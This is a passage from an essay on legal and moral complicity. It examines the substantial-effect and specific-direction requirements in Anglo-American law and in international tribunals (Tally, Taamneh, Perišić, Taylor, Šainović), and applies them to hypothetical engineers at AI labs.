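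Ben is a poor example of the person this objection is meant to protect. His work exists because of the customer's plan, unlike that of someone who serves whoever walks in and learns of the crime halfway through a routine transaction. He also has weeks or months to refuse, and he can ask to work on something else. The objection has much more force for a colleague who maintains the servers Ben's project runs on and hears over lunch what the customer wants.

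## Substantial effect: how much help is enough

If charged with complicity, Ben's colleague who maintains the servers might argue that her help is too slight to count. English and American courts seldom accept that argument if the help was of any use at all. International tribunals require help to have a substantial effect on the crime, so they accept the argument in principle, but they have hardly ever acquitted anyone on that ground.

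### Judge Tally's telegram

The Alabama telegraph case is the usual example of how little help the common law requires. Robert Ross had had an affair with the sister-in-law of John Tally, a circuit judge. On 4 February 1894 Ross left Scottsboro by carriage to catch a train at Stevenson, and four of the woman's relatives, the Skeltons, rode after him with guns. Tally stood guard at the telegraph office in case anyone tried to warn Ross. When a relative of Ross's sent a warning, Tally sent his own telegram asking the Stevenson operator not to let Ross get away. The operator saw the carriage arrive but did not pass on the warning, and the Skeltons shot Ross dead.

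In the impeachment case *State ex rel. Attorney General v. Tally, Judge*, the Alabama Supreme Court had to decide whether Tally was an accomplice to the murder. It held that his standing guard was not enough, because the Skeltons didn't know about it and so could not have been encouraged by it. His telegram was enough, because it delayed the warning. The court said a helper is guilty if he makes the killing easier, even by destroying "a single chance of life" that the victim would probably not have taken anyway. It found Tally guilty and removed him from office.

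The judges stated a broader rule than the case required, because Tally's help was probably considerable. The first bullets hit only Ross's legs, and there was a hotel about a hundred feet away. The judges thought that if he had known four armed men were hunting him, he would have run for the hotel and very probably reached it. Instead he took shelter beside an oil house and watched for three attackers, while a fourth he didn't know about came up behind him.

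Other courts have convicted people whose help really was slight. Hajdin (2024), in *Neutral Business Assistance and the Limits of Complicity Under International Criminal Law*, gives several examples. An English court convicted a man who bought a ticket to hear a saxophonist who had no right to work in the country. An American court convicted a defendant for pointing out a bag of drugs. A New Zealand court convicted a man who overheard burglars' plans and kept watch for them. The burglars didn't know he was there and he never had to raise the alarm, so he contributed no more than Tally did by standing guard.

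The *Model Penal Code* also goes further than the Alabama court, since a person who merely tries to help is an accomplice if the principal commits the crime. The Code's purpose requirement makes this rule less harsh by excluding most shopkeepers and clerks. English law protects them less, as the Coal Board's conviction over a weighbridge ticket shows.

### What the international tribunals require

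International tribunals generally accept knowledge as a sufficient mental state, so they need another way to exclude minor helpers. In 1997, the judges in Duško Tadić's trial set out the conduct element, relying on the trials that followed the Second World War. They said prosecutors must prove that the accused contributed directly and substantially to the crime. They took "substantial" to mean that the help in fact affected the commission of the crime. In the post-war cases, they observed, the crime would probably not have happened in the same way if nobody had filled the accused's role. The accused didn't have to be at the scene, and his support could come before, during or after the crime.

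The Tadić judges asked what would have happened if nobody had filled the accused's role. An engineer who says that the lab would have replaced her does not answer that question, because her replacement would have filled the same role.

A year later the judges in Furundžija's trial dropped the word "direct" because they thought it misleading. They also said that a role in a system is not enough without influence over it, and gave the example of Drosihn, the technician whom the Zyklon B court acquitted. If later judges had followed this influence requirement closely, it would protect most junior employees.

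Later judges have mostly emphasised what prosecutors need not prove. Case Matrix Network's *The perpetrator aided, abetted or otherwise assisted in the commission or attempt* reproduces many of their rulings. The judges who tried the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić called substantial effect a question of fact. They said a helper may be unknown to the principal, and prosecutors need not show that the crime would have failed without him. Grégoire Ndahimana, convicted over the massacre of Tutsis at Nyange church in Rwanda, argued on appeal that the attackers were already determined to kill. The judges answered that the law required no proof of cause and effect. Other judges have accepted that supplying machinery and workers to bury the bodies can have a substantial effect on mass executions.

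The threshold is very low. According to Hajdin, the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals found the contributions of only two defendants insufficient, one of whom had unloaded weapons from his car before an attack on a Bosnian village. Tribunals have counted the work of accountants, architects and even dentists as substantial. The International Criminal Court may require even less, since its treaty doesn't mention substantial effect and one of its chambers said in 2016 that help need not be substantial.

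The appeal judges in Charles Taylor's case thought the substantial effect requirement did enough to protect innocent suppliers without a further requirement of specific direction. If a crime is an isolated act, they said, the fact that the principal could easily have got the same means elsewhere may show that the supplier isn't sufficiently connected to it. But when people commit crimes to carry out a policy, many people contribute to them, and judges should consider whether the accused substantially helped the policy. A chatbot user who plans a shooting commits an isolated crime, and he could probably find much of the same information elsewhere. A lab's decision to train a dangerous system is closer to a policy, and its engineers are among the people who carry it out.

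### Taamneh and the sliding scale

American courts also require substantial assistance in some civil cases, and judges in those cases have said much more about how to assess it. In 2017 a gunman killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul for the terrorist group ISIS. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a statute that makes a person liable for aiding terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". According to Justia's summary of *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the family claimed that the companies knowingly let ISIS use their platforms and recommendation algorithms to recruit and raise money, and profited from advertisements placed on its content.

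Congress had told courts to follow Halberstam v. Welch, a 1983 decision. Bernard Welch killed Michael Halberstam, a doctor who came home while Welch was burgling his house. Linda Hamilton, who lived with Welch, typed letters and kept accounts for the sale of the things he stole. She wasn't at the burglary and didn't plan the killing. The court held her liable for the death anyway, because violence was a foreseeable result of the enterprise she was helping.

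The Halberstam judges required three things. The person whom the defendant helped must have committed a wrongful act that caused an injury. The defendant must have been generally aware of her role in an illegal activity when she helped. And she must have knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong. To decide whether help was substantial, they considered six factors:

- the nature of the wrongful act
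- the amount of help
- whether the defendant was present
- her relationship to the principal
- her state of mind
- how long she helped

Typing letters does little to help a burglary, but Hamilton did this kind of work for years for a man she lived with, and the judges inferred that she knew where the goods came from.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for a unanimous Court that judges should use these factors to decide whether the defendant took a "conscious, voluntary, and culpable" part in the wrong, not as a checklist. Weaker evidence of knowledge calls for stronger evidence of substantial help, and vice versa. Someone who gives a friend a single bullet, knowing whom the friend is about to shoot, gives little help but knows exactly what it is for. A financier who handles most of a terrorist group's money may know less about any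 particular attack, but the size of his help could make up for that.

The Court thought the family's case was weak on both counts. The companies knew in general that ISIS used their services, but the family didn't allege that the companies knew about the Reina attack. The companies treated ISIS like any other user, and their algorithms matched videos to viewers whatever the content. Their main failing was not removing ISIS, and failing to act usually doesn't count as helping. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2023), the Court didn't require a strict connection between the help and the particular attack. Thomas also left room for liability when a company provides a routine service in an unusual way or sells something especially dangerous, as the morphine wholesaler did in Direct Sales.

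A sliding scale fits the way people ordinarily judge helpers, but it is risky in a criminal court, because a jury must be sure of each element and a supplier's size should not make up for doubt about what he knew. The scale also doesn't fix how much weight each factor gets. Suppose the wrong is the lab's decision to expose the public to a grave danger. Asha has a close relationship with the principal as its employee, she has helped for a long time, the wrong is serious, she is present while it happens, and she believes the danger is real. Only the amount of her help clearly counts in her favour, and the Halberstam factors don't settle whether that is enough.

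### Help in the ordinary course of business

Much of the help that companies and employees give wrongdoers is part of their ordinary work, and the size of its effect is a poor guide to whether it is complicity. A haulage company may do more for a murderous government than a man who lends a soldier a rifle. International judges have refused to make an exception for ordinary work. Hajdin cites a 2007 appeal in which judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal held that performing only "routine duties" is no defence for someone who knowingly took part in a crime and substantially affected it.

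American courts have been more cautious. In 2009 a federal judge in New York considered claims that companies had helped South Africa's apartheid government. She ruled that specialised military vehicles and customised computer systems could be substantial help, but that ordinary trucks, computers and loans were too loosely connected to the crimes, even though they made the government more efficient. On this approach Ben's adapted model is substantial help, and his colleague's server maintenance probably isn't.

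Hajdin calls this distinction arbitrary, because money or trucks can do more than weapons to make atrocities easier. Two post-war cases illustrate the difficulty. An American tribunal convicted the industrialist Friedrich Flick, who had given 100,000 Reichsmarks to the SS, while another acquitted the banker Rasche, who had arranged large loans. Hajdin attributes the different outcomes to the fact that lending was Rasche's normal business, whereas making such gifts was not part of Flick's. But the SS could spend borrowed money as easily as donated money, at least until a loan fell due.

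Hajdin himself proposes that help should count as substantial only if it does more harm than good. Food aid to a country that has invaded its neighbour may make the invasion easier to sustain, but it isn't complicity if the lives it saves matter more. Selling weapons that the buyer uses in a massacre will almost never be worth the harm. If a company sells generic goods and nobody can show that the goods made the criminals more effective, Hajdin would presume that the sale is justified. He would still expect the company to stop once it became clear that its goods were making atrocities significantly easier.

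This proposal is attractive because it explains why people praise some help that has terrible side effects. But it would be hard for judges to apply, because the answer depends on whether they consider a single sale or the whole market. One truck sale does society very little good, while a market in which sellers needn't investigate every buyer does a great deal. The burden of proof is another difficulty. If a lack of sufficient benefit is part of the conduct element, prosecutors would presumably have to prove it, whereas under England's Serious Crime Act the helper has to prove that she acted reasonably.

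Asha's infrastructure does good or harm only through what the lab does with it, so under the proposal, whether her help is substantial would depend on whether the lab's risk is worth running. This leads back to an earlier disagreement. Whether the risk is worth running may be the right question, but it is a different question from how much she helped.

### One engineer among 2,000

The amount of help is hard to measure when thousands of people do the work. Suppose Asha's lab has 2,000 technical staff who contribute equally to its next model. She resigns, and the lab needs 90 days to hire someone who can do her job equally well. During that time it works at 1,999/2,000 of its normal speed, so it loses 90 ÷ 2,000 = 0.045 of a day and releases the model about 65 minutes late.

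Suppose also that the release is reckless and that the model causes ten deaths a day for 400 days, or 4,000 in all, until a regulator takes it off the market on a date fixed in advance. If Asha stays, there are at least three ways to measure her part in those deaths.

| Measure | Asha's contribution to the release | Deaths attributed to Asha | Total if each of the 2,000 gets the same |
|---|---|---|---|
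| Necessary to the outcome | None | 0 | 0 |
| Marginal speed-up | 65 minutes | 0.45 | 900 |
| Share of the joint product | 0.05% | 2 | 4,000 |

On the first measure, Asha contributes nothing because the lab would have released the model without her. The same is true of each of her colleagues, so the measure attributes none of the deaths to the people who together built the model. The result also depends on how one describes the outcome. If the outcome is a release at noon on a particular Tuesday, Asha is necessary because without her it would happen at five past one, but so is anyone else whose work kept the release on time, such as the person who fixed the lift.

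The second measure multiplies 0.045 of a day by ten deaths a day, which gives 0.45 deaths per person. It assumes that the other 1,999 people stay and that the lab can hire a replacement, which is reasonable if one person leaves. If everyone left, there would be nobody to train the replacements and perhaps no release. That is why the individual figures add up to 900 deaths rather than 4,000.

The shares in the third measure add up to 4,000 only because the calculation divides all the deaths among the staff and leaves out the executives, the investors and the makers of the chips. It can also attribute deaths to someone who made no difference. If the lab hired one more engineer and had no work for her, her share would still be almost two deaths.

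These figures depend on the assumptions. If Asha were ten times as productive as her average colleague, her departure would delay the release by about eleven hours. If each additional employee adds less to a large project than the one before, the delay might be only a few minutes. The calculation would be even harder at a lab where AI systems write much of the code.

A small marginal effect can also matter when the stakes are high enough. Asha thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people, they would lose nearly a million years of life in total by its happening 65 minutes sooner, or about 99,000 years after allowing for the 10% chance. This estimate assumes that no competitor would cause the same catastrophe just as soon, and it leaves out the benefits of AI, which would also arrive 65 minutes earlier.

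Judges have rejected the first measure, at least as a requirement, and they don't calculate the other two. The Tadić judges' remark about roles suggests a fourth approach, which is to ask what would happen if nobody did Asha's job. If her job means her own post, leaving it empty for a year would make the release a little over four hours late, but if it means building training infrastructure, and nobody at the lab did that, there might be no release. The size of her contribution therefore depends on how broadly a judge describes her role, which the Tadić judgment doesn't settle.

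### The replaceability argument

Many people in Asha's position would say that if they resigned, someone equally able would take the job. The lab would release the same model an hour later, and nearly all the same people would die, so it seems unfair to blame Asha for their deaths. The argument is stronger if her replacement would be less careful, because then her resignation would make things worse.

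The argument that the crime would have happened anyway has had little success in court. Tally's telegram would have been enough to make him guilty even if Ross would almost certainly have died without it, and Ndahimana could not defend himself by pointing to the attackers' determination. The judges in Taylor accepted that the availability of other means might matter for an isolated crime, but Asha's case is different because she contributed to her employer's main project.

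The main moral reply to the replaceability argument is that everyone on the staff can make it. If being replaceable clears Asha, it clears the other 1,999 as well, and nobody who built the model is to blame for what they did together. Suppose twelve people push a stranger's car over a cliff when eight would have been enough. The car would still have gone over without any one of them, but it would be absurd to conclude that none of them did anything wrong.

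A defender of the argument can answer that the executives are still to blame for the release, but a chief executive is replaceable too. If she refused to release the model, the board might find someone who would. A better answer is that the twelve people all wanted to destroy the car, whereas Asha doesn't want anyone to die. That difference is real, but it concerns Asha's state of mind, not whether she is replaceable. It also matters less if the wrong is the release itself, which she is working to bring about. The philosopher Christopher Kutz bases responsibility on taking part in a joint action, however much difference one person makes.

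Asha may also be less replaceable than she thinks. If her successor comes from another frontier lab, her own lab recovers within 90 days, but the other lab is an engineer short. Her resignation makes no lasting difference to the industry only if it draws a new person into the field. How quickly one lab fills a vacancy therefore doesn't measure the effect on the whole industry.

Replaceability is a better guide to what Asha should do next than to whether she shares the blame for what the lab has done. If resigning would change almost nothing and staying would let her prevent some harm, she has a reason to stay. But in a passage Hajdin quotes, John Gardner says that an arms dealer can defend his trade by pointing to the worse dealers he keeps out only if he deals in arms in order to keep them out. On that view, an engineer with good reason to expect a careless successor has a defence if she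 stays to keep that person out of the job, but not if she stays for the salary.

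## Specific direction: from Tadić to Perišić, Taylor and Šainović

An army may fight enemy soldiers on most days and murder civilians on others. Someone who knows this and keeps sending it shells will probably have a substantial effect on the murders, but he can say he was helping the army win a war, not commit crimes. Specific direction is the disputed requirement that help be aimed at the crimes themselves. On 28 February 2013, a tribunal relied on it to acquit a general whom trial judges had sentenced to 27 years in prison. Within eleven months, another court and the same tribunal held that there was no such requirement.

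### A contrast in the Tadić appeal

The phrase comes from paragraph 229 of the Tadić appeal judgment of July 1999. Tadić belonged to an armed group that had killed five men in the village of Jaskići, but prosecutors could not prove that he had killed any of them himself. The appeal judges convicted him through joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine under which people who share a criminal plan are responsible for crimes that other members commit. To support the doctrine, the judges of the ICTY (1999), the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, reviewed post-war trials of mobs, concentration camp staff and militiamen, and distinguished three versions of it. In the first, every member intends the crime. In the second, a person knows of a system of ill-treatment, such as a camp, and intends to further it. In the third, one member commits a crime outside the plan, and the others are responsible if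 they foresaw it as a likely result and willingly took the risk.

The judges then distinguished this from aiding and abetting. A member of a joint enterprise need only do something that is "in some way" directed to furthering the common plan, whereas an aider and abettor does something "specifically directed" to assist, encourage or lend moral support to a specific crime, and that support has a substantial effect on the crime.

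That sentence could mean that the help must be aimed at the crime, not just useful to it. Or it could only identify what the accomplice helps with, which is a particular murder rather than a plan that could include many crimes. The context favours the second meaning, because the judges were explaining joint enterprise and mentioned accomplices for comparison. Judge Arlette Ramaroson later pointed out that "in some way directed" never became a separate requirement for joint enterprise. It would be odd if the same comparison had created a new requirement for accomplices.

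### Ten years of repetition

For the next decade appeal judges often repeated the Tadić sentence on specific direction but hardly ever applied it. In 2001 they approved a definition of aiding and abetting that left it out. They returned to it in 2007, in the case of Vidoje Blagojević and Dragan Jokić, two Bosnian Serb officers who had let others use their brigades' men and equipment for crimes after the fall of Srebrenica. The judges said that nobody had explicitly departed from the Tadić definition, but that a finding that the accused gave practical help with a substantial effect on the crime would often implicitly include a finding of specific direction.

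In 2009 the tribunal appeared to drop the requirement. Veselin Šljivančanin, a Yugoslav army officer, had failed to prevent the torture of prisoners of war for whom he was responsible. He cited specific direction to argue that helping by omission needed a stricter mental element. The appeal judges replied, in paragraph 159 of the Mrkšić and Šljivančanin judgment, that specific direction belongs to the conduct element and is "not an essential ingredient" even there. In December 2012 they saw no good reason to depart from that statement (Lukić and Lukić, paragraph 424).

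Whether specific direction was required made little difference in these cases, because the defendants had been close to the crimes. Sredoje Lukić, for example, was present and armed while civilians were forced into a house that was then locked and set on fire.

### The acquittal of Momčilo Perišić

Perišić became the most senior officer of the Yugoslav army in August 1993. In neighbouring Bosnia, the Bosnian Serb army was besieging Sarajevo, and in July 1995 its men murdered thousands of Muslims at Srebrenica. Perišić ran the system that supplied this army with rifles, machine guns, mortar shells, rockets and training, often without payment. He also persuaded Yugoslavia's Supreme Defence Council to set up a personnel centre, through which Yugoslav officers kept their pay and benefits while serving with the Bosnian Serbs.

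In 2011 two of three trial judges convicted Perišić of aiding and abetting crimes in Sarajevo and Srebrenica. They relied on the 2009 Mrkšić appeal judgment and did not ask whether he had directed his help at the crimes. They also convicted him of failing to punish soldiers who had shelled Zagreb.

In the appeal judgment, ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Momčilo Perišić* (2013), the majority began with precedent and held in paragraph 36 that specific direction was still part of the conduct element, so no court could convict a defendant of aiding and abetting without it. They dismissed the 2009 statement as a passing remark because it was a single sentence in a discussion of the mental element and, in their view, the only case it cited had confirmed the requirement.

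The majority then had to explain why earlier judges had said so little about a supposedly essential element. In paragraphs 37 and 38, it reasoned that direction supplies the "culpable link" between the help and the crime, and that this link is usually obvious. Earlier defendants had guarded the victims, transported the attackers or led a man to the room where others tortured him. When a helper is that close to the crime, evidence of a substantial contribution will normally show direction as well.

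Paragraphs 39 and 40 deal with helpers who are remote from the crime. The judges reasoned that distance in space or time makes a connection between the help and the crime less likely, so a court must consider direction explicitly. They cited a defendant who had unloaded weapons in a Bosnian village six months before an attack. In paragraph 42 they found that Perišić was remote because the two armies were independent and based in different regions, and the trial judges had cited no evidence that he was present when the crimes were planned or committed.

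Paragraph 44 matters most to suppliers. The majority wrote that, in most cases, general assistance that could serve lawful or unlawful activities is not enough on its own to prove direction. In those cases, prosecutors also need evidence of a direct link between the assistance and the particular crimes.

The majority then looked for such a link. They found that the Bosnian Serb army was fighting a war and did not exist only to commit crimes, so helping it did not necessarily mean helping with crime. Carrying out a Defence Council policy of assisting the crimes might have been enough, but the minutes showed its members discussing salaries, shortages and unauthorised deliveries. ICTY's *Appeal Judgement Summary for Momčilo Perišić* (2013) explains that neither the loan of soldiers nor the supplies seemed incompatible with lawful military operations. The trial judges had also been unable to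 conclude that the bullets and shells found at the crime scenes came from the Yugoslav army.

The scale of the aid and Perišić's knowledge of the crimes were still evidence against him. But under paragraph 68, knowledge alone does not establish direction. The evidence was also circumstantial, so it could prove direction only if no other conclusion was reasonable. The majority thought it reasonable to conclude that he had directed the aid to the general war effort, but it did not rule out that he had directed it at the crimes.

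In paragraph 72, the judges anticipate the objection that generals could now escape liability by having others commit their crimes. A commander who controls a puppet force can still be responsible for what it does, and so can one who directs his help at another force's crimes. But one army's assistance to another's war effort is not enough alone. The judges also overturned the Zagreb convictions, because prosecutors had not proved that Perišić had effective control over the soldiers at the time. They ordered his immediate release.

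### Disagreement among the five judges

Only three of the five appeal judges accepted the rule as the judgment states it. Two of them, Meron and Carmel Agius, wrote that if they had been starting afresh they would have considered treating specific direction as part of the mental element, but they kept it in the conduct element out of respect for precedent.

Ramaroson rejected the rule. She thought the majority had invented both the requirement and the distinction between near and remote helpers. She still voted to acquit because she read the analysis as implicitly finding that Perišić did not know his acts assisted the crimes. This is the least convincing of the opinions, because the trial judges had found that he did know, and a person can know that his shells will kill civilians without aiming them at civilians.

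Judge Liu Daqun would have upheld the convictions for aiding and abetting. He pointed out that earlier judges had mostly repeated the Tadić wording without applying it, so requiring specific direction now raised the threshold for liability. He called direction a "red herring" when treated as part of the conduct element, and thought the important question was whether the help had a substantial effect on the crime.

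Liu also relied on facts that carry little weight under the majority's test. The trial judges had found that crimes against civilians were part of the Bosnian Serbs' strategy, and that snipers and gunners had attacked civilians in Sarajevo for three years. Support had gone to the units that committed the crimes. Ratko Mladić, the Bosnian Serb army's commander, had acknowledged that it could not survive without Yugoslav aid. Perišić had urged the Defence Council to keep the aid going, and it continued after Srebrenica. Liu considered this a prime example of aiding and abetting, and said he would not have acquitted even if specific direction were required.

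His last point is strong. Prolonged support for units whose crimes are part of the plan could itself be evidence that the support is directed at those crimes. The majority's answer depended on treating the recipient as the whole army, which had many lawful tasks, rather than as the particular units besieging Sarajevo.

### Charles Taylor's shipments

Perišić's acquittal came while Charles Taylor's appeal was pending before the Special Court for Sierra Leone, and Taylor's lawyers adopted its reasoning. A briefing paper by the Open Society Justice Initiative, a legal human rights organisation, explained that the ruling mattered to Taylor because he had been in Liberia when the rebels he was convicted of aiding committed their crimes in Sierra Leone.

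The weapons were also of a kind that any army uses. The Special Court for Sierra Leone (2013) describes one shipment that arrived by air between September and December 1997. By then the rebels were sharing power with officers who had staged a coup, and they had run down the military stores captured in Freetown. Taylor sent a businessman, Ibrahim Bah, to arrange a purchase. The rebels paid 90 carats of diamonds and $90,000 for a consignment that included 200 rifles, two heavy machine guns, rocket-propelled grenades and 80 boxes of rifle ammunition. They used it in fighting West African peacekeepers and the government's supporters, in mining operations that relied on enslaved civilians, and in committing further crimes.

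In paragraphs 471 to 482 of their judgment of 26 September 2013, the appeal judges held that this mixture did not matter. Help satisfies the conduct element if it has a substantial effect on the crimes, however it is provided. The Special Court's statute required the judges to be guided by the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal rulings, but they noted that the Perišić majority had examined only that tribunal's own precedents. The majority had not claimed that specific direction was required under customary international law, which the Special Court had to apply. Palmer (2017) reports in *Prosecutor v. Charles Ghankay Taylor (SCSL)* that the judges unanimously upheld Taylor's conviction and fifty-year sentence.

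A court might have convicted Taylor even under the Perišić test. He had advised and instructed the rebel leaders, and terrorising civilians was itself their strategy, so the court could have found a direct link to their crimes beyond the supply of guns. However, the Bosnian Serb strategy also included crimes, and that was not enough to convict Perišić.

### Šainović and the return to substantial effect

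Four months later the Yugoslavia tribunal reconsidered the question in the case of Nikola Šainović, a former Yugoslav deputy prime minister, and others convicted over the expulsion of Albanians from Kosovo in 1999. One of them, the army commander Vladimir Lazarević, had regularly inspected his troops in Kosovo during the expulsions, but the trial judges had not found that he was physically present at any of the crimes. If the Perišić rule was correct, the appeal judges would first have to decide whether Lazarević was remote enough from the crimes that specific direction needed explicit proof.

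The majority decided instead that the rule was wrong. IRMCT's *Specific direction*, a case-law extract from the body that took over the tribunal's remaining work, reproduces the two main paragraphs. In paragraph 1649 the majority held that specific direction is not an element of aiding and abetting under customary international law, and that help with a substantial effect is enough if the helper knows it assists the crime. In paragraph 1650 they said that the judgments of 2009 and 2012 had stated the law correctly, and they "unequivocally" rejected the approach in Perišić.

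Judge Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov dissented, including from the decision to take up the question. He thought Lazarević's presence in Kosovo distinguished the case from Perišić's, so the judges could decide it without choosing between conflicting precedents. His objection was sensible, because a court that overrules itself within a year should have a good reason to do so in that case. The majority replied that the parties disagreed about whether Lazarević was remote from the crimes, and that the issue was important enough to settle anyway.

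The bench had changed as well as the reasoning. Two of the four judges in the majority, Liu (presiding) and Ramaroson, had already rejected the rule in Perišić. A defendant's liability for supplying an army seems to have depended partly on which five judges heard his appeal.

### Stanišić and Simatović

Jovica Stanišić, the head of Serbia's State Security Service, and Franko Simatović, one of his senior officers, had supported armed units that committed murders and expulsions in Croatia and Bosnia. In May 2013, three months after Perišić's acquittal, a majority of the trial judges acquitted both men. On aiding and abetting, the majority reasoned that the two men's help had not been specifically directed at the crimes, since the units could also have used it for lawful operations.

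The appeal judges overturned the acquittals in December 2015. They held that the trial judges were wrong to require specific direction and had not adequately explained why the men were not members of a joint criminal enterprise. They ordered a retrial, which began in 2017. In June 2021 the new trial judges convicted both men of aiding and abetting crimes in the Bosnian town of Bosanski Šamac, where forces the two had helped train and deploy had taken part in a violent takeover. Each was sentenced to twelve years in prison.

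The case ended on 31 May 2023, when the appeal judges found that the two men had belonged to a joint criminal enterprise, which covered crimes in several other places, and increased their sentences to fifteen years. Membership requires a shared criminal intent, so the final result didn't depend on the dispute over accomplice liability. It also casts doubt on the first acquittal, because one court had cleared the men of directing their help at the crimes, and another, viewing the evidence differently, found that they had wanted the plan behind those crimes to succeed.

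Perišić's acquittal stood. Prosecutors asked the tribunal to reconsider his case soon after the Šainović ruling, but in March 2014 the judges refused, saying they had no power to reconsider a final judgment. The tribunal's statute allowed review only when someone discovered a new fact that could have been decisive, and a change in how judges read the law did not count as one. The refusal protects people from being tried again whenever judges adopt a harsher rule, but it left Perišić free under a rule that the tribunal had followed for less than a year.

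### What the precedents said and what custom required

The judges in these cases argued about both the tribunal's past decisions and customary law, and a rule can be well established in one without any basis in the other.

The tribunal's own precedents gave the Perišić majority a respectable case. Many judgments had repeated the Tadić formula, and the judges had said in the 2007 ruling that direction would "often" be implicit in substantial help, which suggests that it might sometimes be missing. But the majority's reading of the 2012 judgment is strained, because the judges there had said that the earlier ruling clarified the law and that they would not depart from it. It is also hard to call the requirement settled when judges disagreed about whether anyone had ever applied it. Liu found only one previous judgment that did so expressly, and Ramaroson thought a different one came closest.

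Customary law matters more than a tribunal's repeated wording, because custom bound the defendants when they acted. The wording is some evidence of custom, but it may have been mistaken from the start. The judges in Taylor and Šainović also examined post-war trials and national practice, which the Perišić majority had not done, and found no general requirement of specific direction. A judgment reproduced by Case Matrix Network likewise states as law that prosecutors need not show that the accused specifically directed his acts at the crimes.

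Post-war courts had convicted suppliers without requiring specific direction, and the main support for the requirement was a sentence written to explain something else. A defender of Perišić could argue that the accused should get the benefit of the doubt when custom is unclear. Because the authorities were not evenly divided, this is not a good reason for a narrow rule.

### An army that fights lawfully and commits crimes

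None of this shows whether the rule is good, and legislators could adopt it even if custom doesn't contain it. Suppose a defence official sends an allied army 1,000 mortar shells a month. The army fires 900 at enemy positions and 100 at a crowded market, and the official knows this. He didn't ask for the attacks on the market, and he would send the same shells to any ally.

Under the Šainović rule he is probably an accomplice, because his shells have a substantial effect on the killings. Under the Perišić rule he probably is not, unless prosecutors find more evidence, such as that he sent an extra 100 shells in response to a request mentioning the market.

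The best argument for acquitting Perišić is that few armies fight a war without committing crimes. If knowledge and substantial effect are enough, officials who arm a country that is defending itself could become accomplices whenever its soldiers commit crimes on a large enough scale, and a threatened population might lose help it urgently needs. Opinio Juris' *Why the ICTY's "Specifically Directed" Requirement Is Justified* (2013) supports the requirement on the ground that the tribunal's mental element was only knowledge, so prosecutors did not have to prove that the helper intended to facilitate an organisation's crimes. On this view, requiring specific direction partly makes up for the lack of a purpose requirement.

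The problem with requiring specific direction is that it protects an official who sends shells to an army because the army also does lawful things. If the army stopped fighting enemy soldiers and only shelled markets, he would be guilty, even if he sent fewer shells. A supplier would be safest with a large customer whose crimes are a small share of its activity, even if those crimes kill more people than a small gang could. Remoteness is also a poor guide to responsibility, because the people who can stop the flow of ammunition usually work in a ministry far from the markets being shelled.

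The Zyklon B case shows the problem most clearly. The ICTY judges noted in a footnote to paragraph 44 that the British court had convicted two suppliers despite their argument that the gas was for lawful purposes. The court had heard that they arranged for SS units to learn how to kill people with it in confined spaces. Used this way, the case supports the majority, because the training provides the direct link that general supplies lack.

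But the British court had not made training a condition of guilt. The judge advocate told its members that they had to be sure of three facts: that the gas had killed Allied nationals, that the firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew it was for killing human beings. The training helped to prove that knowledge. The camps also used much of the gas to kill lice. If the firm had trained nobody but had kept filling orders, knowing that some of the gas was for killing people, its owner would still be guilty under the judge advocate's test. Under paragraph 44 he would have an arguable defence, and a rule that gives him one needs a very good justification.

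The majority could reply that an extermination camp is close to a purely criminal organisation, whatever else its staff did. That is probably right, but guilt then depends on whether the court decides that the customer was the camp or the whole SS, which also ran fighting divisions. The same choice between a unit and the whole organisation decided Perišić's case.

Courts have other ways to protect the defence official who arms an ally in good faith. They could require that help substantially affect the crimes themselves, not merely the war, and distinguish an army whose soldiers sometimes commit crimes from one whose commanders have made crimes part of their strategy. They could also allow Hajdin's comparison of the good the help does with the harm. On the facts Liu described, Perišić would have struggled on the first two points, though the comparison would still be difficult where an army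 both commits crimes and protects people from something worse.

### Conduct or purpose under another name

In paragraph 48, the Perišić majority insisted that direction belongs only to the conduct element, though evidence of a person's state of mind can help to prove it. But their own wording mixes conduct with state of mind. They found no evidence that the benefits paid to officers were "tailored" to help them commit crimes, which concerns the assistance itself, but they also said that Perišić's actions were "intended" to aid the overall war effort, which concerns his state of mind.

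To see whether specific direction differs from purpose, suppose two officials sign identical orders sending identical shells to the same unit. One doesn't care where the shells land, and the other privately hopes they will hit the market. If direction is a matter of conduct, the two officials are in the same position, and both may go free even though one wanted the killings. If the private hope makes the difference, direction is the same thing as purpose. It would then be hard to justify requiring explicit proof of it only for remote helpers, since a person's purpose doesn't depend on how far away he is.

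In the reverse case, an official doesn't care whether the market is hit but supplies a targeting table for it because the customer asked for one. He has no wish to see anyone killed, so he may fall outside a strict purpose rule, yet his help is plainly aimed at the crime. Direction in this sense is an alternative to purpose. It depends on what the help was made for, and it resembles the test American courts have used to distinguish customised goods from ordinary ones.

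This version of specific direction is more defensible than the one in Perišić, as long as it is not the only way to establish guilt. Tailored help is strong evidence of knowledge and is unlikely to arise by accident in ordinary trade. But a supplier can also give untailored help, such as a tin of pesticide or a mortar shell, to people whose crimes they know in detail.

Ben's adapted model is aimed at the detentions in this sense, whatever he feels about them. Asha's infrastructure is aimed at training the lab's next model, not at any user's crime. If that training is itself the wrong, she could hardly say her help was meant for something else.

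## Moral complicity as a matter of degree

On the same evidence, Momčilo Perišić faced 27 years in prison under a rule that did not require specific direction and none under a rule that did. Criminal law has to allow such jumps because a court can only convict or acquit. Moral blame needs no such cut-off because it can be slight. The legal thresholds are therefore relevant to moral blame only to the extent that the reasons for them are.

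### Which reasons carry over from the courts

Fair warning matters in criminal law because the state can lock people up. Moral blame doesn't carry that penalty, so a man who abandons a friend in trouble can't complain that nobody published a rule against it. A weaker form of the requirement still applies to blame, since it would be unfair to blame a helper for contributing to something she had no way to find out about.

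Moral blame needs proof too, but the standard of proof should rise with the harm the blame will do. A colleague who is 60% sure that Ben knew about the detentions doesn't have enough evidence to convict him, but she can reasonably stop trusting him with similar work. If she names him on social media, he may lose his job and receive threats, and no judge will have tested her evidence. A public accusation therefore needs proof closer to what a court would require.

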